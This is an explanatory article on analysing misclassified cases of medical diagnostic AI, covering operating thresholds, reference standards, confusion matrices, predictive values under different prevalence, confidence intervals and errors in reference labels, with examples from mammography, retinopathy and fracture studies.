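# Failure analysis of misclassified cases in medical AI

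## What counts as an error of a diagnostic model

A diagnostic AI model is a computer program that uses a medical image or a patient's record to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers usually report its quality in one or two summary figures, which don't show which patients the model gets wrong, why, or what harm the errors do. Failure analysis investigates these questions by examining misclassified cases, in which the model's answer differs from the diagnosis that the investigators accept as correct. Which cases count as misclassified therefore depends on two choices, how to convert the model's output into an answer and which diagnosis to accept. Changing either choice can lengthen or shorten the list of errors without any change to the model.

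### From score to answer

Most diagnostic models are classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes such as "cancer" and "no cancer". An image classifier computes a single number, the score, from the brightness values of the pixels, through a long series of calculations that its developers have tuned on past cases with known diagnoses. A classifier for patient records does the same with data such as ages and laboratory values. A higher score means a stronger suspicion of disease. Someone has to set an operating threshold, and the software then labels every case that scores above it positive and every other case negative.

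Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran a commercial system from Lunit on 249,402 breast screenings in southern Denmark. The system scores each X-ray view from 0 to 100%, and the investigators used the highest score in an examination as its overall score. With the threshold set at 79.75%, the system flagged 1,292 of the 2,033 cancers in the sample. Raising the threshold to 80.99% reduced that to 1,273, so 19 cancers that had counted as found now counted as missed.

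Thresholds for the same company's system can differ by much more than that. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) followed the vendor's advice and treated any score above 10% as a recall (a call back to the clinic for more tests). A tumour with a score of 40% therefore counts as detected in that study but as missed in the Danish one.

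In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should follow from the decision at hand. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between an extensive and a conservative operation. Experts often recommend a threshold of 10%, because missing a cancer does far more harm than operating too extensively on a benign tumour. A threshold of 50% is common, according to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, but there is no medical reason to prefer it. If a woman with an estimated risk of 12% turns out to have a benign tumour, her case is an error at a threshold of 10% but not at 50%.

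### The reference standard and the four outcomes

Investigators use a reference standard to determine which diagnosis to accept as correct. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015) defines this as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition, and reserves the term "gold standard" for an error-free reference standard. Depending on the disease, the method may be a biopsy, surgery, follow-up or the verdict of an expert panel. Without a reference standard, investigators can identify disagreements but not errors. *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* makes this distinction for human readers, calling a difference between two reports a discrepancy and counting one of them as an error only when an appropriate reference standard contradicts it.

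Comparing the model's answer with the reference diagnosis gives four possible outcomes for each case. A patient with the disease is a true positive if the model flags them and a false negative if it doesn't. A patient without the disease is a false positive if the model flags them and a true negative if it doesn't. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it doesn't flag.

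The number of errors attributed to a model can depend heavily on the reference standard. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British evaluation of Google's mammography system, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) followed 115,973 women for 39 months after a screening. Using the same images for both measurements, the study found that the system had a sensitivity of 54.1% for all 2,001 cancers that came to light in that time, missing roughly 920. For the 876 cancers that the screening itself had detected, its sensitivity was 91.3%, with roughly 76 missed.

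Neither count is wrong, but each biases the analysis. The longer follow-up includes tumours that may not have been visible at screening. Some of these are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, had four breast radiologists review the screening mammograms of 120 women with interval cancers alongside the later diagnostic images. The radiologists still judged 56 of the 120 screening mammograms to be normal. A model that doesn't flag such a mammogram has missed a cancer by the follow-up standard, though an expert would find little on it to act on. The narrower standard excludes every cancer that the human readers missed, including those a model might have caught.

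### Same AUC, different patients

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Researchers who want a figure that does not depend on it usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing yields 0.5 and a perfect ranking yields 1. The figure describes the ranking as a whole, so two models can share it and still fail different people. Four invented patients are enough to show this:

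| Patient | Reference standard | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disease | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | Disease | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| C | No disease | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | No disease | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Pairing each patient who has the disease with each one who does not gives four pairs. Each model ranks three of them correctly, so each has an AUC of 0.75. At a threshold of 0.4, both have a sensitivity and specificity of 50%. But model 1 misses patient B and model 2 misses patient A. If A has a slow-growing tumour and B an aggressive one, the choice between the models matters a lot, but the difference does not appear in any summary figure.

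Real models behave this way too. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several networks on five kinds of medical image. The copies of a network differed only in the random numbers that filled its last layer before training. Almost all the copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy (the share of correct answers, which the researchers used instead of AUC). Yet the copies gave differing answers on 1.2% of images in the most stable pairing of network and dataset, which involved blood cells, and on 50% in the least stable, which involved breast ultrasound. For some patients, then, the diagnosis depended on the random numbers used. These percentages overstate how often any two copies would differ, because they include every image on which even one of the 50 copies differed from the rest.

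### Algorithmic errors and failure modes

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) also defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output of an AI system, but it singles out errors that follow a pattern. It defines a failure mode as a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions, so the same error will recur whenever those conditions do. In one audit it describes, a hip fracture detector had an overall error rate of 2.5%, but the rate was 50% among patients with abnormal bones or joints. An error rate that high in one group is a property of the system rather than bad luck, and a hospital can act on it, for instance by sending those patients' X-rays straight to a radiologist. The experiment by Lockfisch and colleagues separates chance errors from systematic ones in another way, since some of the copies misread certain images while all of them misread others.

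More contentiously, Liu and colleagues also count correct outputs as errors when they clearly come from a flawed decision process, because such outputs signal a high risk of future errors. For example, a model for detecting pneumothorax (air that has leaked into the space around the lung) had learned to detect the chest drain that doctors often insert to treat it. Its AUC was 0.94 on X-rays that showed a drain and 0.77 on X-rays that did not. A correct answer on an X-ray with a drain doesn't help the patient, because a doctor has already found and treated the disease. It also suggests that the model will miss the disease in patients still waiting for a diagnosis.

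The case for the wider definition is strong in that example but weaker elsewhere, mainly because calling a process flawed requires evidence of what the process was. Liu and colleagues themselves list the lack of reliable ways to explain a model's output among the special dangers of AI. Mammography offers firmer evidence than most fields, since many systems mark the spot that raised the score. Koch and colleagues checked those marks for cancers that had received the highest risk score. The marks were in the right place for all 126 cancers detected by screening, but in the wrong place for 27 of the 120 interval cancers. Those 27 look like errors under the wider definition, but radiologists had judged the screening mammogram normal for 19 of them, so there may have been no visible tumour to mark. A misplaced mark isn't enough to determine whether the high score was luck or reflected something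 else about the breast that is associated with a later cancer.

Counting right answers with wrong reasons as errors would also make comparisons with radiologists unfair, because it would hold the model to a test that radiologists do not take. At the two British services where Kelly and colleagues could check locations, the system's sensitivity was 61% if it only had to flag the right woman and 55% if it also had to mark the right lesion. They had no human figure to compare with the 55%, because radiologists do not routinely mark suspicious lesions digitally. Counting such cases as errors would also obscure what happened to patients, since a woman whom the clinic recalls for the wrong spot may still have her cancer found. It is better to count these cases as correct and list them separately as warnings.

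### Why model errors may differ from human errors

Liu and colleagues expect that what hospitals already know about radiologists' errors will not carry over to AI models. They attribute 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging to failures of perception, in which the reader does not notice a visible abnormality. The causes they list include subtle findings, an incomplete search of the image, and a tendency to overlook a second abnormality after finding a first. They write that AI is not susceptible to the last two, and conclude that a model that equals human readers in overall performance will probably make different errors, with different consequences for patients.

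The review *Error and discrepancy in radiology* puts the share of perceptual errors at 60–80%. There is little doubt about that range, but conclusions about AI drawn from it are less certain. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reviews eye-tracking research, including a study in which readers had looked directly at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Most of those misses therefore came from failing to recognise the abnormality or from dismissing it, and a classifier can fail in much the same way when it gives a faint tumour a low score.

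Models that work from written instructions can also miss findings outside the task they are given. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, wrote 64 short radiology scenarios that each paired a lung nodule with a second, life-threatening finding. Four language models reported the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but in only 8% to 53% of scenarios when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule. The scenarios were constructed texts and the models are no longer the newest, but the omission closely resembles the one human readers make.

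Direct comparisons show that people and models miss different patients. In the Danish screenings, the radiologists who read each mammogram first had a sensitivity of 63.5% and a specificity of 97.7%. At its higher threshold, the AI system reached 62.6% and 97.7%. Despite these similar figures, Kühl and colleagues found that in 23% of cancers one caught the tumour and the other missed it. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* found almost the same proportion. Of 454 cancers, AI alone detected 66 and radiologists alone detected 38.

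Disagreement on that scale does not prove that machines fail in a different way from humans, since copies of a single model also disagree with one another. Testing that requires looking at the cases. Van Winkel and colleagues examined 26 cancers on which AI and human readers had differed. The 15 that the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for the 11 that human readers missed. The sample is tiny, but the Danish data show a similar tendency. The AI system found fewer of the tumours up to 10 mm than the first readers did, and more of those between 21 and 50 mm. However, its advantage on the larger tumours came only from interval cancers, most of which the human readers had by definition passed over. Some of the contrast between human and machine therefore results from the reference standard.

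Models that reason in words may differ even more from humans in the kinds of errors they make. For *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists sorted 100 wrong answers from AI models that interpret both images and text. They attributed 51% to faulty reasoning from features the model had described correctly, and only 27% to failures of perception. This is nearly the reverse of the human pattern, although the questions came from a benchmark designed to demand reasoning.

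### The order of the work

Investigators cannot assume in advance what a model's errors look like, and the order in which they investigate them matters. They first count the false negatives and false positives at the chosen threshold. Then they check the reference diagnosis of each apparent error, because clinicians would otherwise spend hours explaining mistakes that the model never made. Clinicians next review the remaining errors one case at a time. Patterns they notice, such as repeated misses in deformed hips, suggest how to group the cases and test for a failure mode. Finally, once investigators know how often each kind of error occurs and which patients it affects, they assess how much harm it would do to those patients.

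## Building and reading the confusion matrix

A confusion matrix is a table that counts cases by their true class and by the class the model assigned. With two classes it has four cells: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. In the tables below, each row holds the cases of one true class and each column holds the cases the model assigned to one class. Some authors swap rows and columns, so it helps to check the labels before comparing published tables. Before filling in the cells, investigators have to make several choices, each of which can move cases from one cell to another or out of the table.

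### Images, lesions or patients

Suppose a scan shows three tumours in one patient. The largest covers 9,800 pixels and the other two cover 100 each, and the model marks only the largest. Its sensitivity is 100% if the investigators count patients, 33% if they count tumours and 98% if they count pixels. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) gives a similar example, in which a model misses whole lesions but still has nearly perfect pixel-level sensitivity. Counting patients suits decisions about whom to recall, while counting tumours suits monitoring a known cancer, where a small new tumour matters.

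Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Metrics Reloaded* that a confusion matrix of lesions has no true negatives, because nobody can count the places where there was no lesion and the model marked none. Specificity, accuracy and AUC are therefore meaningless, and investigators report a measure such as false positives per image instead. They also need a rule for how closely a mark must overlap a lesion to count as a hit. A mark that falls just short of the required overlap produces two errors, a false positive for the mark and a false negative for the lesion, so loosening the rule slightly can turn both into a single true positive.

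Results for images do not carry over to patients either. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina, usually involves several photographs per person. Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care*, tested a commercial system called DAIRET at a hospital in Lodi, Italy, with two photographs of each eye, and counted each patient once, by the worse eye. If a system wrongly flagged 5% of healthy photographs, made these errors independently, and flagged a patient whenever it flagged any of the four photographs, only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of healthy patients would get a negative result. Errors in the same patient tend to coincide, so the real drop from 95% would be smaller. Its size for DAIRET is unknown because the manufacturer does not document how the software combines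 the four images into one answer.

Sometimes the available data determine whether a confusion matrix counts images or patients. In *ORDER-DR*, Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a retinopathy model on one public collection of photographs, APTOS 2019, and tested it on another, Messidor-2. They counted images because their files had no common patient identifier. Messidor-2 contains two images per examination, so one person with an unusual retina can be counted twice in the same error cell.

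### A threshold from other data

Investigators should choose the operating threshold before they see the test results. Maier-Hein and colleagues require a separate set of cases for this step. If investigators try fifty thresholds on the test cases and keep the best one, the quality of the resulting matrix will be partly due to luck.

Sheng and colleagues followed that rule by choosing three thresholds on a reserved part of APTOS and applying them unchanged to 1,744 Messidor-2 images. Of these, 457 showed referable retinopathy (moderate or worse, the usual point at which a patient should see a specialist). With the main threshold, the model missed an average of 267 of the 457 over three training runs. The researchers chose the strictest threshold to find at least 99% of referable cases in the reserved images. With it, the model missed only three cases on average in further APTOS images, but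 147 in Messidor-2. Fixing a threshold in advance prevents the choice of threshold from biasing the count, but doesn't ensure that the threshold suits new patients. A hip fracture detector had the same problem at a second hospital.

Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, used the same two collections to measure how changing the threshold affected errors. Their model's best cut-off for the probability of referable disease was 0.187 on APTOS and 0.007 on Messidor-2. Fitting the threshold to Messidor-2 raised sensitivity there from 35.0% to 67.6% but lowered specificity from 96.6% to 77.7%. They repeatedly chose the threshold on four fifths of the images and counted errors on the remaining fifth, so that a chance fit would not inflate these figures. However, the confusion matrix at the new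 threshold describes a model adjusted with local diagnoses, and a hospital that simply installs the software would not have that adjustment.

Some clinical researchers object to any use of thresholds in evaluation, arguing that developers over-tune them to one dataset and that the right trade-off differs between clinics. Maier-Hein and colleagues report the dispute and make thresholds optional for this kind of task. This is reasonable for comparing models, but failure analysis requires a threshold because without one there are no misclassified cases to examine.

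### Patients without an answer

A confusion matrix can make a model look better than it is if it leaves out cases where the image was too poor to read or the model gave no answer. Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, tested a smartphone-based retinal camera with built-in AI at a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. Their matrix covers 1,198 people, with 10 true positives, 1 false negative, 4 false positives and 1,183 true negatives, for a sensitivity of 90.9%. It leaves out 232 people whose eyes could not be photographed, mostly because of dense cataracts, and another 159 who had no gradable image of either eye. These two groups make up about a quarter of the adults enrolled.

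The missing quarter was not a random sample: among those who remained after the first exclusion, 35% of people with known diabetes had no gradable eye, compared with 10% of everyone else. Of the 52 people with known diabetes whose images were gradable, 8 had referable retinopathy. If the disease was equally common among the 28 whose images were not gradable, the table omits about four more cases, and the system found 10 of roughly 15 cases rather than 10 of 11. This is a rough estimate. The investigators did not treat unreadable images as healthy. They referred these patients to an eye clinic, along with others who needed further examination, but only 218 of the 739 people referred completed the examination.

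DAIRET has no "ungradable" output, so every patient in Lodi received a result. Vassallo and colleagues found that the software mostly flagged poor images as suspected disease, so some of its false positives were caused by poor photography. The reference standard was incomplete for 33 patients, who had no full report from the ophthalmologist, and the software had cleared 15 of them. In the matrix, it found all 25 referable cases. If all 15 unverified patients had also had referable disease, its sensitivity would have been 25 out of 40, or 62.5%. That is very unlikely, because only 2.4% of the verified patients had referable disease. If one of the 15 had it, sensitivity would have been 96%.

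Exclusions can also differ between the readers or models under comparison. *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI*, a pilot study in Oslo, excluded images that the human graders could read and the software could not. A screening service would have to examine those patients another way, so for the service these exclusions are system failures. *A retrospective comparative study of ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-VL2 for C-TIRADS-based risk stratification* compared how two general-purpose AI models rated thyroid nodules on ultrasound images. One analysis excluded indeterminate ratings, which left 193 cases for one model and 174 for the other. The two results therefore cover partly different patients, and a model that gives indeterminate ratings on hard cases may get a better result.

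A better table has an extra column for "no answer". Investigators can then report sensitivity twice, once among all patients with the disease and once among only those who received an answer.

### Raw counts, rows and columns

Take an invented test of 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill:

| | Model positive | Model negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 45 | 855 | 900 |
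| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Dividing the correct answers in each row by the row total gives a sensitivity of 90/100, or 90%, and a specificity of 855/900, or 95%. Dividing the correct answers in each column by the column total gives the predictive values, which a doctor needs to interpret a patient's result. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who are ill, is 90/135, or 66.7%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who are healthy, is 855/865, or 98.8%. One in three flagged patients is healthy, which a reader might not expect from the sensitivity and specificity alone.

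A table of percentages is ambiguous unless its authors state what they divided by. *LungCNET* (2026), a comparison of six models for lung scans, avoids this by printing both the count and the percentage of the true class in each cell. One of the six, ResNet50, correctly classified 110 of 113 malignant cases, or 97% of the row. But it also labelled 46 other images malignant, so only 110 of its 156 malignant predictions, or 71% of the column, were correct.

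Raw counts are the safest thing to publish because readers can calculate every percentage from them. Readers can work back from percentages to counts only when a paper gives enough detail. For example, they can rebuild the table above if they know that there were 100 ill patients and 900 healthy ones, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* rebuilt matrices this way, but found that many studies reported too few figures for the calculation.

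### The same model where disease is rarer

The predictive values in the invented test depend on the fact that 10% of its patients were ill. This share is the prevalence. The next table keeps sensitivity at 90% and specificity at 95% and changes only the prevalence, again among 1,000 patients:

| Prevalence | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
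|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 94.7% | 90.5% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 66.7% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 15.4% | 99.9% |

At a prevalence of 1%, the model still flags only 5% of healthy patients, but there are now 990 of them and just 10 ill ones. Their false alarms outnumber the true positives by more than five to one. In general, the positive predictive value equals

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

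Investigators enrich many test sets by adding ill patients until they make up a third or a half of the cases. They do this because a random sample of 1,000 people from a screening programme might include only a handful of cancers, too few to measure sensitivity. But the proportions within the columns of an enriched matrix do not match those seen in practice. A developer who tests the invented model on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients can truthfully report that 95% of its alarms are correct, yet when a screening service uses the model, 85% of its alarms will be false.

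The Lodi study offers a published matrix from ordinary care, where disease is rare. Vassallo and colleagues compared DAIRET's two possible answers with the grade the ophthalmologist gave:

| Ophthalmologist's grade | Suspected | Not suspected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 161 | 705 | 866 |
| Mild | 85 | 75 | 160 |
| Moderate | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 271 | 780 | 1,051 |

If any retinopathy counts as disease, sensitivity is 110/185, or 59.5%, and the positive predictive value is 110/271, or 40.6%. If only referable retinopathy counts, sensitivity is 25/25 and the positive predictive value is 25/271, or 9.2%. The narrower definition changes the 85 flagged patients with mild disease from true positives to false positives, and the 75 unflagged ones from false negatives to true negatives. With the same sensitivity and 76.0% specificity for referable disease, the system would have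 a positive predictive value of about 81% in a test set where half the patients had referable disease.

The table also shows why assuming a fixed sensitivity is risky. DAIRET flagged 53% of mild cases and all the moderate ones, so its sensitivity for any retinopathy depends on the proportion of each. With equal numbers of mild and moderate cases, it would be about 77% instead of 59.5%. Enrichment with advanced cases therefore inflates the row percentages too, and no prevalence formula can correct for that.

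Sensitivity can also fall when a model is applied to a different population. For referable disease on APTOS, the model of Boumeshed and colleagues had 127 true positives, 10 false negatives, 14 false positives and 215 true negatives. On Messidor-2, it had 160, 297, 44 and 1,243. Specificity changed little, but sensitivity fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. The decline looks much milder in the predictive values, with the positive value falling from 90% to 78% and the negative value from 96% to 81%.

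### How much a few errors can prove

The hypothetical model missed 10 of 100 ill patients, but it would probably have missed a somewhat different number in another 100. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. The textbook formula takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which here gives 4.1% to 15.9%. This formula works badly for small counts. With zero observed misses, it gives a range of 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the model could never miss an ill patient.

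Wilson's interval avoids that defect. For an observed rate p among n cases, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For 10 misses in 100, the confidence interval for the miss rate is about 5.5% to 17.4%, so the model's true sensitivity may be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. If a second model missed 6 of another 100 patients, that would not be enough to show that it is better.

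Caution matters most when the matrix shows no errors. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, known as the "rule of three". A model with no misses among 25 ill patients may therefore miss about 12% of them. For their 25 out of 25, Vassallo and colleagues give a sensitivity of at least 86.3%, or up to 13.7% missed. Their limit is slightly wider because their two-sided method allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.

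Per-class accuracy is least certain for rare classes, which have few images. *Explainable ensemble transfer learning for skin lesion classification with multi-method explainability validation* reports perfect classification of vascular lesions, but this is based on 13 images and the paper's confidence interval runs from 77.2% to 100%. For dermatofibroma, a benign skin nodule, the model was right on 7 of 8 images, with an interval of 52.9% to 97.8%. A claim that one model classifies dermatofibroma better than another would depend on one or two images.

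The number of ill patients limits what a study can establish about misses, however many healthy patients it enrols. Sam and colleagues calculated beforehand that they needed 139 people with referable disease to measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points. They found only 11, so the confidence interval around their measured sensitivity of 90.9% extends down to 58.7%.

These intervals cover only the chance variation in which cases entered the test. They are calculated as if every case were independent, so they are too narrow when two images come from one person. They also leave out variation from training the model. Boumeshed and colleagues trained theirs four times, changing only the random starting numbers, and sensitivity on Messidor-2 ranged from 16.0% to 35.0%. The interval for the best of the four was 30.6% to 39.6%, which excludes the worst result.

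### Matrices with several classes

With three or more classes, the correct answers lie on the diagonal of the table and every other cell is a particular confusion. *Detection and classification of lung cancer using sequential hybridization* (2026) reports results for 450 lung scans, 150 of each class, from which the whole table follows:

| True class | Called normal | Called benign | Called malignant |
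|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 145 | 5 | 0 |
| Benign | 3 | 146 | 1 |
| Malignant | 4 | 6 | 140 |

The overall accuracy is 431/450, or 95.8%. The off-diagonal cells show that more than half of the 19 errors are cancers the model missed, including four it classified as normal. The recall of a class is the share of its cases that the model recognises, which is the same as sensitivity when all other classes are grouped together as negative. Recall is lowest for malignant scans, the class that matters most, at 93.3%, compared with 96.7% for normal scans and 97.3% for benign ones.

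The zero in the top right corner, which the study treats as a key finding, means that the model called none of the 150 normal scans malignant. By the rule of three, this result is still compatible with a false alarm rate of 2% on normal scans. Suppose that a clinic sees 90% normal, 9% benign and 1% malignant scans. If the observed rates held exactly, about 94% of the scans the model called malignant would be malignant. If it wrongly called 2% of normal scans malignant, only a third would be. A test set with equal classes cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

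Some classes have a natural order. Retinopathy has five grades, from 0 (none) to 4 (the most severe), and confusing grades 0 and 4 is worse than confusing neighbouring grades. Plain accuracy counts both errors equally, so researchers often use weighted kappa, which gives larger errors more weight and compares the weighted total with the total expected by chance. In the usual version, the weight of each cell is the squared distance between the true and the given grade, divided by the largest squared distance. With five grades, an error between neighbouring grades has a weight of 1/16 and an error between grades 0 and 4 has a weight of 1. The count expected by chance in each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of cases. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the weighted observed errors to the weighted expected errors, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance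 agreement.

Weighted kappa penalises an error more when it is further from the true grade. In an invented example of 100 patients, 50 have no disease, 30 have mild disease and 20 have severe disease. Two models each classify 90 patients correctly and misclassify 10 of the severe cases. With quadratic weights, an error of one grade counts as 1/4 and an error of two grades counts as 1. The first model classifies the ten patients as mild, so its weighted errors total 2.5, against 26.5 expected by chance, and its kappa is 0.91. The second classifies them as healthy, so its weighted errors total 10, against 27.5 expected by chance, and its kappa is 0.64.

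Kappa and accuracy can give opposite rankings. Sheng and colleagues compared ten models on Messidor-2, and the one with the highest kappa (0.64) had the lowest accuracy (52%). Grading every image 0 would have given 58% accuracy. The model's high kappa came from changed thresholds that made it much less likely to assign grade 0. It graded 85 of the 110 most serious cases (grades 3 and 4) too low before the change and 50 after it. But with the new thresholds, it also graded more than a third of the healthy images as diseased.

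That may be a good trade-off, but the same thresholds left a serious weakness. Of 347 images with grade 2, the model still placed 264 in grade 0 or 1, down from 283. Referral begins at grade 2, so mistaking grade 2 for grade 1 can leave a patient without an appointment. Kappa gives this error the same low weight as a confusion of grades 3 and 4, which does not affect whether the patient is referred. Recall for each grade shows such problems more directly. On Messidor-2, the model of Boumeshed and colleagues recognised 96% of grade 0 images, four of the 270 grade 1 images, 19% of grade 2 images and 8% of grade 3 images.

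An ordinary confusion matrix needs exactly one true class per case, but one image can contain several findings, such as a brain scan with both a tumour and multiple sclerosis. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend splitting such a task into separate yes-or-no questions, with one matrix for each. If the model reports the tumour but not the multiple sclerosis, the scan is a true positive in one matrix and a false negative in the other. The software in the Liberian study also looks for glaucoma and age-related macular degeneration, but Sam and colleagues evaluated it only on retinopathy, so their matrix has no information about errors on the other two diseases. Separate matrices also do not show how often the model misses two findings in the same person, so investigators have to count those cases themselves.

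### Choosing summary measures

No single metric captures everything in the matrix, and *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein et al.), written by a consortium of more than 70 experts, advises against relying on one. It recommends publishing the whole matrix whenever the number of classes is manageable, adding a metric for each class, reporting AUC whether or not there is a threshold, and giving confidence intervals throughout.

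Some researchers accept accuracy as an overall measure only where all errors are equally serious, the test set has the same mix of classes as the target population, and there is no need to compensate for rare classes. Their counterexample has 10,002 cases, of which one is positive. The model misses that case and raises one false alarm, but its accuracy is still 99.98% because it gets the other 10,000 right.

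If the mix of classes in the test set differs from the one in practice, they suggest balanced accuracy, the average of the recalls of all classes. In the invented test it is 92.5% at any prevalence, as long as sensitivity and specificity don't change. This makes it useful for comparing studies, but it doesn't show what share of alarms are false. The Matthews correlation coefficient is high only when sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values are high. For the invented model it falls from 0.75 at a prevalence of 10% to 0.36 at 1%.

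For ordered grades, the consortium prefers expected cost to weighted kappa, which it criticises for depending heavily on prevalence and sometimes giving paradoxical results. Expected cost is the average cost per case, where each cell of the matrix has its own cost, so a missed referral can count for more than a harmless confusion between neighbouring grades. The drawback is that someone has to decide how much worse one error is than another.

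### The patients behind the counts

Even a complete matrix with intervals does not show which patients are in each cell. The two models in the earlier four-patient example have identical matrices, yet each misses a different person. The counts also do not show why the errors occurred. Boumeshed and colleagues ran one model twice on the same Messidor-2 images, the second time without a contrast-adjustment step, and sensitivity for referable disease fell from 35.0% to 21.9%. Someone with only the two matrices could not tell whether the drop came from image processing, a different camera or sicker patients.

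The matrix also does not record what happens to people afterwards. In the Lodi study, the matrix for any retinopathy contains 75 false negatives, all with mild disease that did not require referral. In another clinic, the same number could include people about to lose their sight. Investigators therefore need to keep a list of the case identifiers in each cell so that they can go back to the images and records, first to check whether the reference diagnosis was right.

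## Checking whether the model or the label was wrong

The label stored with each case, its reference diagnosis, is sometimes wrong. When it is, a correct answer from the model appears in the confusion matrix as an error. Investigators therefore check the labels of apparent errors before looking for causes. But checking only those labels makes the model look better than it is.

### How labels go wrong

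Labels in large datasets often come from software that searches radiologists' reports for mentions of a disease. Brin, Gilat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*, used such software to study an AI system for pulmonary emboli (blood clots in the arteries of the lungs) on 1,534 heart scans. The AI system correctly flagged 12 scans with emboli that the software had not found in the reports. In two of these, the radiologist had described the clot, but the software had missed it.

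Extraction errors do more damage when the disease is rare. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, tested a fracture detector in a Taiwanese emergency department and had two physicians check the labels extracted from 200 reports. The paper reports agreement on 193 of the 200, although the counts in its table add up to 189. The extraction software had found a fracture in 2 of the 94 reports in which the physicians found none. Two errors are too few to establish a rate, but if 2% were typical, the roughly 20,300 fracture-free cases in the main study would have produced about 400 false fracture labels, and the study had only 579 fracture labels.

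Labels from a single reader contain that reader's mistakes. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (2026), a test of software for neck fractures, includes 25 cases on which the first two radiologists disagreed. One radiologist matched the final reference diagnosis in 12 of them, the other in 13, and the AI in 15. If the investigators had used either radiologist's readings as labels, about half of those 25 labels would have been wrong or undecided.

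Other labels are right about the patient but record something the image could not show, as Koch and colleagues found for many interval cancers. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reports an even higher share from Switzerland, where radiologists saw no sign of cancer on 82 of 119 earlier mammograms (69%). Studying the image will not explain why a model missed such a cancer.

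Without follow-up, a correct flag can be counted as a false positive. In the British screening study, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system had flagged 25% of the later interval cancers and 25% of the cancers detected at the next screening three years later. A study that ended with the first screening would have counted the flags on these roughly 280 cancers as false positives. Some of the flags were probably right by chance, since the system marked the precise lesion in only 58% of the interval cancers it flagged and 53% of the flagged cancers found at the next screening. Follow-up is even scarcer once a model is in use.

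### Stronger and weaker reference standards

The table ranks reference standards from strongest to weakest. This is a rule of thumb, because no single ranking holds for every disease. A standard ranks higher the more directly it shows whether the disease is present and the less it depends on the image given to the model.

| Reference standard | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Surgery or biopsy, with long follow-up of patients who had neither | The needle can miss the diseased tissue, and follow-up takes years |
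| A more accurate test, such as CT to check an X-ray | Doctors mostly order it for patients they already suspect |
| Several experts who read independently and see later evidence | Experts can share a blind spot |
| Several experts who see only the original image | They cannot find disease that the image does not show |
| One expert, or the routine report | One person's oversight becomes the truth |
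| Software that extracts a label from the report | It adds its own errors to the radiologist's |

Labels in one dataset can differ in reliability. Patients whom a doctor suspected of cancer may have a biopsy result, while those who seemed healthy have only a report. The labels behind the model's false positives are then less reliable than those behind its false negatives, so they need more checking.

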